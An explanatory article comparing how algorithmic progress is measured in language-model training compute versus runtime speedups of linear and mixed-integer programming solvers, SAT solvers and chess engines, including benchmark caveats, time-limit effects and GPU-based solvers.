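# Comparing training-compute savings in machine learning with runtime speedups in solvers and chess engines

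## What the two kinds of measurement count

Algorithmic progress is improvement in what a program achieves with a fixed amount of hardware or computation. Researchers usually report it as a multiplier, and the multipliers differ enormously between fields. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) extrapolates from a fitted trend that better training methods improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as about 22,000 times more computation would have. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that better algorithms alone made linear optimization programs about nine times faster over a period roughly twice as long.

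The two figures count different things, so dividing one by the other does not show that machine learning has improved some 2,400 times more than linear optimization. The factor of 22,000 is a reduction in the compute a developer uses once, to train a model. The factor of nine is a reduction in the time a finished program takes to solve a problem, and the user spends that time again on every new problem.

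### The problems and the programs

*An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines a linear program as the problem of making a linear function as large or as small as possible under linear constraints, with variables that may take fractional values. Suppose a workshop earns 5 per table and 4 per bench. A table takes 6 hours and one sheet of wood, a bench takes 4 hours and two sheets, and the workshop has 24 hours and 6 sheets. With x tables and y benches, the task is to maximize 5x + 4y subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, and x, y ≥ 0. The best plan is 3 tables and 1.5 benches, which earns 21. A concrete problem given to a solver, such as this one, is called an instance. Real instances can have millions of variables.

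A mixed-integer program requires some or all variables to be whole numbers, since the workshop, for example, can't sell half a bench. Rounding the fractional answer doesn't always give the best plan. Here, rounding down gives 3 tables and 1 bench, which earn 19, while 4 tables and no benches earn 20. Most modern solvers find such answers by branch-and-bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number rule and gets the plan worth 21. It then splits the problem into a version with at least two benches, where the best plan earns 18, and a version with at most one, where the best fractional plan earns about 20.7. The second version still includes a fraction of a table, so the solver splits it again, into at most three tables (19) and at least four (20). Each version of the problem, including the original, is a node in a search tree. The finished tree has five nodes and proves that 20 is the optimum,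 because no branch can beat it.

SAT, short for propositional satisfiability, concerns formulas whose variables are either true or false. The survey article *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* gives this small one:

(x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃) AND (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR NOT x₃) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₂ OR x₃)

Setting x₁ and x₂ to true and x₃ to false makes every bracket true, so the formula is satisfiable. To show that a formula is unsatisfiable, the solver has to rule out all 2ⁿ settings of its n variables, which it does by deductions that eliminate many settings at once. Engineers translate questions about hardware designs, software and planning into such formulas and use a SAT solver to answer them.

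Chess engines also search a tree, but a node is a position on the board and a branch is a legal move. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 positions after one move each. An engine cannot follow every line to the end of the game. It stops at some depth, uses an evaluation function to estimate which side is better in the positions it has reached, and works back up the tree, assuming that each side chooses its best move. It then returns a move, usually without any proof that it is the best one.

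Chess players measure strength in Elo, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A player rated 200 points higher should take about 76% of the points, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, pointed out that when an engine's speed doubles repeatedly, the number of positions it searches grows exponentially but its Elo rating grows only linearly, so the same improvement can look accelerating or steady depending on which measure is plotted.

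A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures its error (called the loss), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Ho and colleagues approximate the number of operations in training as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

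Once training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed. Running the network, called inference, needs only the forward pass, which takes about a third as many operations per token as training. A single answer takes little computation, but every query requires it again.

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, which is done once. Runtime compute is the number used each time a system solves an instance, picks a move or answers a query; for language models, it is also called inference compute. Offline compute includes training compute and all other computation done before the first instance arrives, such as tuning a solver's settings and building tables.

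### Two formulas with one form

Solver researchers run an old and a new program on the same instance and the same hardware, and compare the running times T:

runtime speedup = T(old) / T(new)

A drop in running time from 90 seconds to 10 is a ninefold runtime speedup. Doing both runs on the same computer removes the hardware factor, the part of a total speedup that comes from faster machines.

Machine learning researchers compare amounts of training compute, C, at equal performance:

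compute-equivalent gain = C(old) / C(new)

Here C(old) is what the older method, the reference algorithm, needs to reach some level of performance, and C(new) is what the newer method needs to match it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, illustrates this with a graph of capability against training compute, on which a better method shifts the curve to the left by the size of the gain. Multiplying the gain by the compute a developer used gives "effective compute", the amount the older method would have needed for the same result.

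Both formulas fix a level of performance, then divide the computation or time the old method needs to reach it by the amount the new method needs. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, acknowledge taking this approach from computer science, where researchers judge a sorting algorithm by how much computation it needs to produce a correctly sorted list. Similarly, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, measure progress in the open-source chess engine Stockfish by how much less computing or running time a later version needs to play at the same level.

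### Four things that can differ

Two ratios of this form can still differ in which cost they count, what they accept as the same performance, at what scale they take the measurement, and what they do with cases that defeat the old method. The usual choices on cost and performance are these:

| Field | Cost in the ratio | "Same performance" |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and mixed-integer programming | Running time per instance | A proved optimum |
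| SAT | Running time per formula | The formula decided, either way |
| Chess | Computing or time during play | Equal Elo |
| Language-model training | Training compute, paid once | Equal loss or benchmark score |

Researchers chose what to count partly based on what they wanted to know. Hernandez and Brown counted training compute because they cared more about which systems could be produced than about the expense of running them. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) studied techniques that developers add after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser, and recorded one-time and per-use costs separately. They argue that the one-time cost matters more for demonstrating a capability, and the per-use cost for large-scale deployment.

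The choice of unit also matters, because running time depends on memory access and the number of processor cores as well as on arithmetic, whereas an operation count measures only the arithmetic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) mentions FlashAttention, a faster implementation of one part of a language model, which saves time and energy without changing the operation count. It is therefore a runtime speedup with a compute-equivalent gain of exactly 1, meaning no gain.

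"Same performance" is a strict condition for solvers, since the optimal value of an instance does not depend on which program finds it. Equal loss is a looser condition, because two models can have the same average error and fail on different questions. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be as useful overall as five times the training compute. Equal gains in benchmark points can also represent very different improvements. Hernandez and Brown compare two five-point rises in accuracy. Going from 89% to 94% cuts errors by a little under half, while going from 94.99% to 99.99% cuts them by a factor of about 500. Converting points into compute avoids this problem, but the result still depends on the choice of benchmark.

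Some studies instead fix the computing resources and measure performance. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, counted how many formulas each solver could decide with a limit of 900 seconds per formula. Such a count does not convert into a speedup. If one solver decides twice as many formulas as another, the count does not show whether the weaker one needed slightly more than 900 seconds for the rest or far longer.

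Every gain is also measured at a reference scale, which may be a problem size, playing strength or compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues account for this by treating the gain as a function f(C). If the old method reaches some performance with budget C, the new method reaches it with C/f(C). One number describes the improvement completely when f is constant, but if f changes with C, the gain at a given budget also depends on whether that budget is the old method's or the new one's.

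Suppose the new method needs f(C) = √C units of compute to match the old method with C units, where a unit is some small budget. If the old method has 100 units, the new method needs 10, so the gain is 10. Davidson and colleagues start with the improved model instead. They add the new technique to a trained model, estimate the training budget at which a model without the technique would match it, and divide that budget by the original model's training budget. If the improved model has 100 units, the old method needs 10,000 to match it, so the gain is 100, even though both calculations compare the same two methods.

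For solvers, scale affects the measured speedup through the choice of instances and the method of averaging. Suppose a test set has two instances. The old and new programs both solve the first in 10 seconds, but the new program cuts the second from 1,000 seconds to 10. The individual speedups are 1 and 100, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 10. Dividing the old total time of 1,010 seconds by the new total of 20 gives a speedup of about 50, because the second instance accounts for most of the old total.

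If the old solver never finishes an instance, T(old) has no value. Researchers can drop such instances, which removes the cases where progress was greatest, or they can use the time limit as T(old). If the new solver needs 10 seconds, the speedup is then 360 with a one-hour limit and 8,640 with a 24-hour limit. Koch and colleagues conclude that a study can report an arbitrarily large speedup if it adds instances the old programs cannot solve and extends the time limit. They therefore report solved and unsolved instances separately.

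Training comparisons have a similar difficulty. An old method's performance may level off, so that no amount of compute reaches the target, and Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain can then be undefined. More often, the old method might reach the target but nobody has paid for the training run, so the researcher estimates C(old) by extending a fitted curve. That estimate can be too high or too low, whereas a time limit usually understates how long the old program would have taken.

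### Why the number of uses matters

It may be impossible to say which of two programs is more efficient, even when they give equal answers, run on equal hardware and solve every case. Suppose program A needs no preparation and takes 100 seconds per instance. Program B needs 1,000,000 seconds of preparation, about eleven and a half days, and then takes 1 second per instance. Measured by running time per instance, B is 100 times faster.

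Solving a single instance takes 100 seconds with A and 1,000,001 seconds with B, including B's preparation, so A is about 10,000 times faster. B's total time becomes lower at a little over 10,100 instances. At a million instances, A takes 100 million seconds and B takes 2 million, a ratio of 50 in favour of B. Spreading one-time preparation over later uses is called amortization. Across a million instances, B's preparation adds one second to each. The ratio approaches but never reaches 100 as the number of uses grows.

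A third program, C, needs half of B's preparation time and has the same running time. In the terms used for trained models, this is a compute-equivalent gain of 2, and the runtime speedup is 1. Someone who solves one instance saves almost exactly half of the total time by switching from B to C. Someone who solves a million instances needs 1.5 million seconds instead of 2 million, a saving of a quarter.

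## Linear and mixed-integer programming solvers, 2001 to 2020

The best-known comparison of old and new optimization solvers concerns a single linear program. The example comes from Martin Grötschel, an optimization researcher in Berlin, and appears in a box in *Designing a Digital Future*, a review of federal computing research that the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published in December 2010. A production planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of roughly 43 million. The report attributes a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 to better algorithms.

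The 82-year solve time for 1988 is almost certainly an extrapolation. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes what appears to be the same model, with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002, Robert Bixby, a developer of the commercial solver CPLEX, started solving it with the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, which took 29.8 days. On the same computer, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives about 82 years, which is probably where the 1988 figure came from. If so, the algorithmic speedup was measured on one machine, but the hardware speedup of 1,000 was estimated.

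"Algorithm" here covers how a method is carried out as well as the method itself. The method on Bixby's slide is the primal simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. It moves from corner to corner of the set of feasible plans, improving the objective as it goes. Much of the gain therefore came from carrying out an old method better.

The advisers presented the model as "just one example", but coverage of the report soon dropped that qualification. *Progress In Algorithms Beats Moore's Law*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, credited algorithms in general with a gain of over 43,000-fold in 15 years. The University of Washington computer science department's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011) noted that the New York Times took up the report's broader statement in March 2011, that gains from algorithms often far exceed those from processors.

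### Averages over many models

Larger test sets give much smaller numbers. Koch and colleagues summarize earlier studies of CPLEX, each of which compared versions of the program over hundreds or thousands of instances:

| Study | Versions compared | Instances | Geometric mean speedup | Large or hard instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby (2002), linear | 1997 to 2001 | 677 | 2.3 | Over 20 above 500,000 rows |
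| Bixby and others (2004), mixed-integer | 1997 to 2002 | 758 | About 12 | 528 where the old version took over 27 hours |
| Lodi (2010), mixed-integer | 1991 to 2007 | 1,734 | 67.9 | Not given |
| Achterberg and Wunderling (2013), mixed-integer | 2002 to 2012 | 2,928 | 4.71 | Up to 78.6 |

Linear programming solvers became faster by a mean factor of 2.3 between 1997 and 2001, but the gain on large or difficult instances was many times the average. A user with a model of a million rows might have seen a twentyfold improvement.

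Some of the larger speedup on hard instances comes from how researchers pick them. Solver running times are erratic, and even reordering an instance's rows and columns, which leaves the problem mathematically unchanged, can greatly change the time. Instances picked because the old version was slow on them therefore include some that were slow only by chance, and the new version would look faster on those even without any improvement. This effect inflates the measured speedups, though it could hardly explain a factor of 528.

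Time limits, by contrast, make the measured speedup too low. Achterberg and Wunderling stopped each run after 10,000 seconds. The old version reached that limit on 732 instances and the new one on 87, so the true mean speedup was higher than 4.71. Lodi also counted how many of 1,852 mixed-integer programs CPLEX solved within 30,000 seconds. The 1991 version solved 15.0%, and the 2007 version solved 67.1% on the same hardware.

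Bixby reports a far larger speedup for the same period, 29,530-fold between 1991 and 2007, by multiplying the speedups from each CPLEX version to the next. Lodi's direct comparison of the first and last versions gives 67.9-fold. Both test sets had 1,852 models and the same time limit. *Designing a Digital Future*, a report to the White House, cites a figure close to Bixby's, about 30,000-fold between 1991 and 2008.

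Multiplying the speedups between successive versions can give a larger total than comparing the first and last versions directly, if different instances are informative at different steps. Suppose the time limit is 30,000 seconds. One instance takes version A 1,000 seconds and versions B and C 1 second each. On another, A and B both run out of time and C takes 30 seconds. Counting timeouts as 30,000 seconds, C is 1,000 times faster than A on each instance, so the mean speedup is 1,000. When A is compared with B, only the first instance is useful, and it gives a speedup of 1,000. When B is compared with C, the researcher may drop the first instance as too easy, and the second also gives a speedup of 1,000. The product of the two steps is then one million. It is unclear how much of the gap between 68 and 29,530 arose in this way.

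Bixby extends the chain of comparisons through versions of Gurobi, a rival solver, and finds a machine-independent speedup by a factor of over 1.1 million between 1991 and 2015. Hernandez and Brown point out that Gurobi's chief executive, who had an incentive to show large gains, designed this benchmark and did the analysis. However, they expect that the time limit made the older solvers look better than they were.

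### Old and new solvers on one computer

Koch, Berthold, Pedersen and Vanaret wanted to measure the progress of the whole field rather than a single product, so for every instance they took the time of whichever solver was fastest. They called the result the virtual best solver. Their practical reason was that, in earlier tests, the three main commercial solvers had about the same average time, yet on single instances the fastest could be faster than the slowest by a factor of 1,000.

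The old virtual solver consists of CPLEX 7 (2000), Xpress 14 (2002) and, for linear programs only, MOSEK 3 (2003). The new one consists of CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0 and Xpress 8.11, plus MOSEK 8.1 and COPT 1.4 for linear programs only. The new group has more solvers for both linear and mixed-integer programs, so its oracle has more to choose from. A user would have to buy every solver and run them all side by side to get the same times.

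For the linear test set, the researchers started with instances that Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University uses in public benchmarks. They added three large energy models from their own work and the linear programs obtained by dropping the whole-number requirement from the instances of MIPLIB 2017, a standard library of mixed-integer problems. They then removed linear programs that took the old solvers under 10 seconds or the new ones under 1 second, which left 60. For the mixed-integer test set, they combined the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB and removed instances that were too quick to time, were numerically troublesome, or could not be solved by the new solvers within six hours, which left 339.

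Removing the easy instances raises the average speedup, because the old solvers already solved them quickly. Removing 12 instances that the new solvers could not finish leaves out cases where two decades of work had not been enough. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that any such threshold changes the result. They also think the linear instances favor the new programs, since people tend to collect problems that are hard for current solvers.

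Old and new programs ran on the same computer, an eight-core Intel i7 from 2018 or later with 64 GB of memory. To measure the hardware speedup separately, the researchers ran old code on both an 870 MHz Pentium III and the i7. On 33 linear programs, the 2000 version of CPLEX ran 21 times faster on the newer machine, with a range from 16 to nearly 47. For these tests, CPLEX used the barrier method, which moves through the interior of the feasible region instead of along its corners.

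A second test used 16 network-flow problems and a part of CPLEX. The old and new versions took exactly the same number of iterations, so this part had apparently not changed in 20 years. According to Koch's slides on the study, the old version averaged 1,146 seconds on the Pentium and 55.6 on the i7, and the new version averaged 55.8 on the i7. The hardware speedup was therefore about 20-fold. When the i7's other cores were fully busy, however, the average rose to 121 seconds and the speedup fell to a little over 9-fold.

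For instances that both virtual solvers finished within 24 hours, the results were as follows:

| Problem type | Instances both solved | Algorithmic speedup | Hardware factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 56 of 60 | About 9 | About 20 | About 180 |
| Mixed-integer | 105 of 339 | About 50 | About 20 | About 1,000 |

The averages are shifted geometric means. To average running times this way, a researcher adds a constant to each, takes the geometric mean and subtracts the constant again:

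shifted mean = [(t₁ + s)(t₂ + s)…(tₙ + s)]^(1/n) − s

The shift s reduces the influence of very short times. Suppose two instances take 0.01 and 100 seconds. If the first time falls to 0.001 seconds, the plain geometric mean drops by a factor of about 3, although a saving of 0.009 seconds is too small to notice. With a shift of 10 seconds, the mean stays at about 23.2 seconds.

A factor of 50 over 20 years is an improvement of about 22% a year, but the speedup varies widely between instances. Both virtual solvers took about two seconds on the instance nw04. On neos1171737, the old code took more than 32 hours on the Pentium and the new code took 2.67 seconds on the i7, a total speedup of 43,725. The old code explored 28,354 nodes of its search tree on that instance, while the new code needed only one. Most new techniques for mixed-integer programs work by shrinking the tree. The old solvers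 finished two of the 339 instances without branching, and the new ones finished 25.

The "algorithmic" factors also include some benefit from newer hardware. Koch and colleagues ran the old and new solvers on the same eight-core machine. They ran the new ones with one thread and with eight, and kept the better time. Apart from two barrier codes, the old solvers could use only one core, so any gain the new ones made by running in parallel counts as algorithmic.

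### Instances the old solvers never finished

The factor of 50 covers fewer than a third of the mixed-integer instances. No old solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems (62%) in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set within 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers solved these 149 in a geometric mean of 104 seconds, and 123 of them in under ten minutes. A speedup cannot be calculated for these problems because there is no old running time to compare against.

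Instead of using the time limit itself as the missing time, a researcher can use a PAR score (for penalized average runtime), which charges a multiple of the limit, so PAR10 charges ten times as much. Koch and colleagues applied several rules to MIPLIB 2017:

| Time limit | Charge equal to limit | 10 times limit | 100 times limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

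All six numbers come from the same solvers. The lowest is close to the 50 that the researchers found on instances both groups of solvers could solve, and the highest is over 200 times the lowest.

The spread comes from the time counted for each failure. Suppose the old solvers fail on a share p of the instances and the new ones solve them all. Multiplying the time counted for each failure by k then multiplies the geometric mean of the speedups by k^p. With a 24-hour limit, counting each failure as ten times the limit instead of the limit itself raises the result from 335 to 1,647, a factor of 4.9, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.69. That is somewhat more than 62%, presumably because the calculation leaves out some of the 240 instances. The result grows without bound as k increases, though k does not measure anything about either program.

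Extending the time limit to a day mainly increases the time counted for instances the old solvers still fail to solve, although it does give them more chance to finish. Across all the mixed-integer instances, only 14 took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours. They solved nearly every instance they could solve at all within the first 2 hours.

Koch and colleagues therefore keep the speedup of 50 and the 62% separate. They also reject dividing one day by 104 seconds, which would give a speedup of 830. That figure would be a lower bound if it applied to each instance, but as an average it would depend on the one-day time limit.

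The fiftyfold speedup for mixed-integer programs applies only to models that could already be solved in 2001. Someone whose scheduling model took 15 minutes then can expect it to take about a second now, including the gains from faster hardware. For models that were out of reach in 2001, the more relevant fact is that most of those in a standard library can now be solved, although five instances from the 2003 edition remained unsolved even after large efforts. The old solvers could eventually finish almost all linear programs if they had enough memory. The ninefold speedup for linear programming, which Ho and colleagues and others compare with estimates from machine learning, therefore describes progress in its field much more fully than the fiftyfold figure does for mixed-integer programming.

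### Tuning and memory

Both factors could be too high for a user with a new problem. Developers tune their solvers on public benchmarks, and Koch and colleagues say that heavy tuning on the 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB clearly helped the newer solvers. Their tests also used default settings throughout. Defaults have improved, so an expert adjusting the settings might have sped up an old solver more than a new one, though newer solvers also have more settings to adjust.

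Mittelmann tries to detect tuning by keeping some instances secret. *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2025) gives results for 49 public linear programs and for a full set of 65 that includes 16 undisclosed ones. Adding the hidden instances raised one solver's time from 4.87 to 6.87 times the leader's, as expected if the solver had been tuned to the public ones. The ratio hardly changed for COPT, a commercial solver, and fell from 4.13 to 2.22 for one GPU program. The hidden instances evidently differ from the public ones in other ways too, so the check can at most suggest tuning.

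Commercial rivalry has also made the 2022 study hard to extend. Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019, slides updated to March 2026) reports that in 2018 Gurobi advertised itself as 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress on 99 selected MIPLIB 2017 instances, although only the full set of 240 is a valid benchmark. Gurobi apologized, but the makers of CPLEX and Xpress had their solvers' results removed. Gurobi also withdrew in August 2024 (Mittelmann, *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*). Today's public tables therefore lack all three programs that made up the study's new virtual solver for mixed-integer problems. In the latest run, COPT solved 219 of the 240 instances within two hours each, and the open-source solver HiGHS solved 162.

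Old 32-bit programs could address at most 4 GB of memory. Koch and colleagues regard the move to 64-bit computing as the main change in linear programming because it made far larger instances solvable. The instance zib03, with 29 million variables, became public in January 2008. Barrier methods needed about 256 GB of memory to solve it, which few people had. The first solution, in 2009, took 139 days, partly because the program kept data on disk. A later run on 88 cores took 16.5 hours, making it about 200 times faster. The ninefold average excludes these gains, which required both bigger machines and programs rewritten to use them.

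### Linear programming on GPUs

In 2020 no leading solver used graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple operations in parallel. The simplex and barrier methods repeatedly factorize large matrices made up mostly of zeros, which is hard to spread over a GPU. PDLP, the approach that changed this, avoids factorization and builds on an iterative algorithm called the primal-dual hybrid gradient method.

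Suppose the task is to minimize cᵀx subject to Ax = b and bounds on x. The method keeps a candidate plan x and a list y with one price for each constraint. Each iteration updates both:

x′ = proj(x − η(c − Aᵀy))

y′ = y + σ(b − A(2x′ − x))

The first line lowers the cost of the plan at current prices, then moves any variable that has crossed a bound back to that bound. The second line adjusts the price of each constraint that the plan violates. The step sizes are η and σ. Each iteration only multiplies by A and its transpose, which a GPU does quickly, but the method may need very many iterations to reach high accuracy.

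As Lu and Tang (2026), in *H-PDLP*, recount, PDLP first ran on ordinary processors (CPUs), and cuPDLP then adapted it to GPUs and came close to commercial solvers on standard benchmarks. GPU versions are now available in NVIDIA's cuOpt and in Gurobi, HiGHS, COPT and Xpress. Mittelmann's October 2025 table of 65 linear programs shows where this has led:

| Program | Hardware | Mean time (seconds) | Solved |
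|---|---|---|---|
| PDLP | CPU | 421 | 50 |
| cuPDLPx, a successor to cuPDLP | GPU | 41.1 | 61 |
| COPT | CPU | 25.3 | 65 |
| cuOpt | GPU | 22.4 | 62 |
| COPT | GPU | 21.2 | 64 |

On average, a data-center GPU gave COPT an advantage of about 20% over a desktop CPU. Even this comparison favors the GPU programs, because Mittelmann gave them a time limit of 1,000 seconds and the CPU programs 15,000. If each failure is scored as the full time limit, and cuOpt would still have failed on the same three problems with 15,000 seconds, the longer limit would raise its mean to about 27 seconds, slower than COPT on the CPU.

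Although these averages are close, solve times on individual instances can differ enormously. In *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025), one GPU program took 3.2 seconds on an instance that took Gurobi 1,862 seconds, but 12,935 seconds on another that Gurobi solved in 413. Matt Miltenberger's *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* shows that in January 2026 a virtual best solver, which uses the fastest program for each instance, would have needed 31% of cuOpt's mean time. A study that used Koch's oracle could therefore record a large gain from GPU programs even though the best GPU program is barely faster on average than the best CPU program.

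Vendors can likewise choose which speedups to advertise. NVIDIA has advertised cuOpt as over 5,000 times faster than CPU solvers. It reported an average speedup of just over 2 for a newer GPU version of the barrier method, compared with a popular commercial CPU solver on large public instances. The 5,000-fold claim has the same weakness as Grötschel's example when people quote it without naming the instance.

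The strongest evidence for the new approach comes from very large problems. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (2026) includes a routing problem with 1.185 billion variables. Eight H200 GPUs solved it in 593 seconds, or 933 seconds including preparation. The published CPU run of PDLP took 21 hours, and Gurobi did not reach the target. Even at this scale, the speedup depends on the reference algorithm. On a supply-chain model with 201 million variables, a GPU run took 224 seconds in total, which is about 300 times faster than PDLP on a CPU but only about 40 times faster than Gurobi.

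These comparisons don't always hold the quality of the answer fixed. Rothberg (2026) of Gurobi writes in *Hybridizing PDHG and Interior-Point Methods* that the gradient method is often faster than its alternatives but typically much less accurate. In *D-PDLP* (2026), COPT was fastest on Mittelmann's public instances even at a loose tolerance of one part in 10,000. Some users also need a solution at an exact corner of the feasible region, which simplex methods supply directly. COPT, running on a CPU, took 52% longer to produce one than to find any sufficiently accurate solution.

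For mixed-integer programs, GPUs have so far helped more with finding good solutions than with proving them optimal. *Expanding the focus introducing the MIPfeas benchmark* (2026) describes a benchmark, run by the software company GAMS, of how quickly solvers find good solutions. In the results that Mittelmann shows for 233 instances, cuOpt on an H100 GPU found a feasible solution for 225 and proved optimality for 57, while a composite of commercial solvers found a feasible solution for 227 and proved optimality for 180. A team from ZIB, a Berlin institute, won a 2026 competition for GPU methods for finding good solutions. Its program left an average gap of 8.84% to the best known value when it used both CPU and GPU, compared with 19.57% on the CPU alone.

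How much of the gain in linear programming is credited to hardware and how much to algorithms depends on which computer the comparison holds fixed. On Mittelmann's CPU, switching from COPT to PDLP makes the average time about 17 times longer. Moving from PDLP on that CPU to cuPDLPx on a GPU cuts the average time by a factor of about 10, though cuPDLPx also contains algorithmic improvements. The new method is a poor choice for typical instances without a GPU, and the older simplex method can make little use of one. Any split of the combined gain into a hardware factor and an algorithmic factor therefore depends on which change comes first.

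On a computer without a GPU, PDLP counts as algorithmic progress mainly for giant instances such as the routing problem, which it solved on a CPU when Gurobi could not. If the computer has a GPU, the whole improvement counts as algorithmic because older solvers don't use it. Koch and colleagues likewise credited the new solvers with whatever they gained from eight cores. If their study were repeated in 2026, the measured speedup for linear programming would be larger on a machine with a GPU than on a CPU-only machine, even with the same instances and programs.

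## SAT solvers: new programs on old machines against old programs on new machines

Koch and colleagues measured hardware and algorithms in separate tests, whereas Fichte and colleagues compared the two directly. They ran SAT solvers from 2003 on a computer from 2019, and solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a computer from 1999, and found that each combination solved almost the same number of formulas. This result depends heavily on the starting date, because the largest change in SAT solving came shortly before 2003.

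### From backtracking to clause learning

In the early 1990s, most solvers that could prove a formula unsatisfiable used a backtracking method called DPLL, after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The solver gives one variable a value and works out what follows. If all but one of the entries in a clause (a bracket of entries joined by OR) are false, the last one must be true. If every entry in a clause is false, the solver has reached a conflict, so it returns to its latest choice and tries the other value.

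Suppose a formula contains the clauses (NOT x OR NOT y OR z) and (NOT x OR NOT y OR NOT z). The solver sets x to true, chooses values for ten unrelated variables, and then sets y to true. The first clause forces z to be true, which makes the second clause false. The conflict arises only because x and y are both true, but a DPLL solver keeps no record of that. If setting y to false fails too, the solver changes one of the ten unrelated variables and tries y again. It can reach the same conflict up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times.

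Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) traces each conflict to its cause and adds a clause that rules it out, in this case (NOT x OR NOT y). The solver then sets y to false as soon as x is true, whatever the other ten variables are. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced this design in the solver GRASP in 1996. Chaff, from 2001, made it fast on large formulas, partly by checking a clause only when one of two "watched" entries becomes false. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* explains that CDCL solvers can find exponentially shorter proofs than DPLL solvers.

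In Marques-Silva's timings, which Grace reproduces, the 1994 solver Posit took 311 seconds on an instance called bf1355-638, and GRASP took 0.02 seconds. However, he chose this instance, among others, to illustrate fast progress, and Grace could not establish whether both programs ran on the same hardware.

### The time leap experiment

The idea for this comparison came from a thought experiment by Sebastian Stiller about mixed-integer programming. Fichte and colleagues used a 467 MHz Pentium III as the old machine and a 2.6 GHz Xeon as the new one. Both ran recent versions of Linux. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 formulas. The researchers left out parallel solvers, so the newer machine's extra cores did not count as hardware progress.

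| Solver | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Jerusat (2003) | 38 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift (2003) | 43 | 105 |
| Glucose (2016) | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 72 | 187 |
| Any of the three old solvers | 53 | 134 |
| Any of the three new solvers | 124 | 198 |

On average, the old solvers decided 41 formulas on the old machine and 91 on the new one. The new solvers averaged 92 on the old machine and 186 on the new one.

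Which side wins depends on how the solvers are compared. The best new solver on the old machine and the best old solver on the new machine each decided 105 formulas. When each new solver is paired with each old one, the new solvers win five of the nine comparisons, lose three and tie one. The old solvers win by 134 to 124 if a formula counts when any solver in the group decides it. Fichte and colleagues conclude that neither side clearly won, but that the new solvers had a slight advantage.

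The periods are also unequal. The machines are 20 years apart, but the solvers are only 13 to 16 years apart, which favors hardware.

The choice of old solvers matters even more. In the first version of the experiment, Fichte and colleagues used GRASP, zChaff (a version of Chaff) and siege, and did not check the answers. The new solvers led by an average of 94 formulas to 80. In *The SAT Museum* (2023), Biere, Fleury and colleagues called that version "bogus" because some old solvers had given wrong answers. zChaff had reported within 0.1 seconds that one unsatisfiable formula was satisfiable. They argued that removing such errors would make the new solvers look much better. In the extended version of 2021, Fichte and colleagues checked the answers and replaced GRASP and zChaff with Jerusat and Forklift. The new solvers' lead shrank to less than two formulas because Forklift was much stronger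 than GRASP and zChaff.

The comparison would have strongly favored algorithms over hardware if it had started before clause learning. Fichte and colleagues also tested programs that Donald Knuth wrote to represent different periods of SAT solving, all in the same style and without hardware-specific optimizations. His DPLL program, which backtracks without learning clauses, solved 6 formulas on each machine, so twenty years of hardware progress did not increase its total. His CDCL program, which adds clause learning, solved five times as many on the 1999 machine (30) and 98 on the 2019 one.

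*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* cites the time leap as confirming that "algorithmic progress dominates". The results from the Knuth programs support this for a period that includes the invention of clause learning. For progress since 2003, the main experiment shows new programs on old machines and old programs on new machines performing about equally well.

### From counts to a speedup

A near-tie in the number of solved formulas gives a rough ordering of the two contributions but no multiplier. Better hardware alone adds about 49 solved formulas and better solvers alone add 51, but both together add 145, so the gains don't simply add up. They don't multiply either, since multiplying the two separate ratios would predict about 202 solved formulas, more than the test set contains.

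To get a speedup, one needs the whole curve of instances solved against time. Let t(n) be the time limit per instance at which a solver decides n instances. On a single machine,

speedup at n = t(old, n) / t(new, n)

The table gives results only for a 900-second time limit. On the 2019 machine, Forklift solved 105 formulas within that limit and Glucose solved 188, but Glucose could have solved 105 in far less time.

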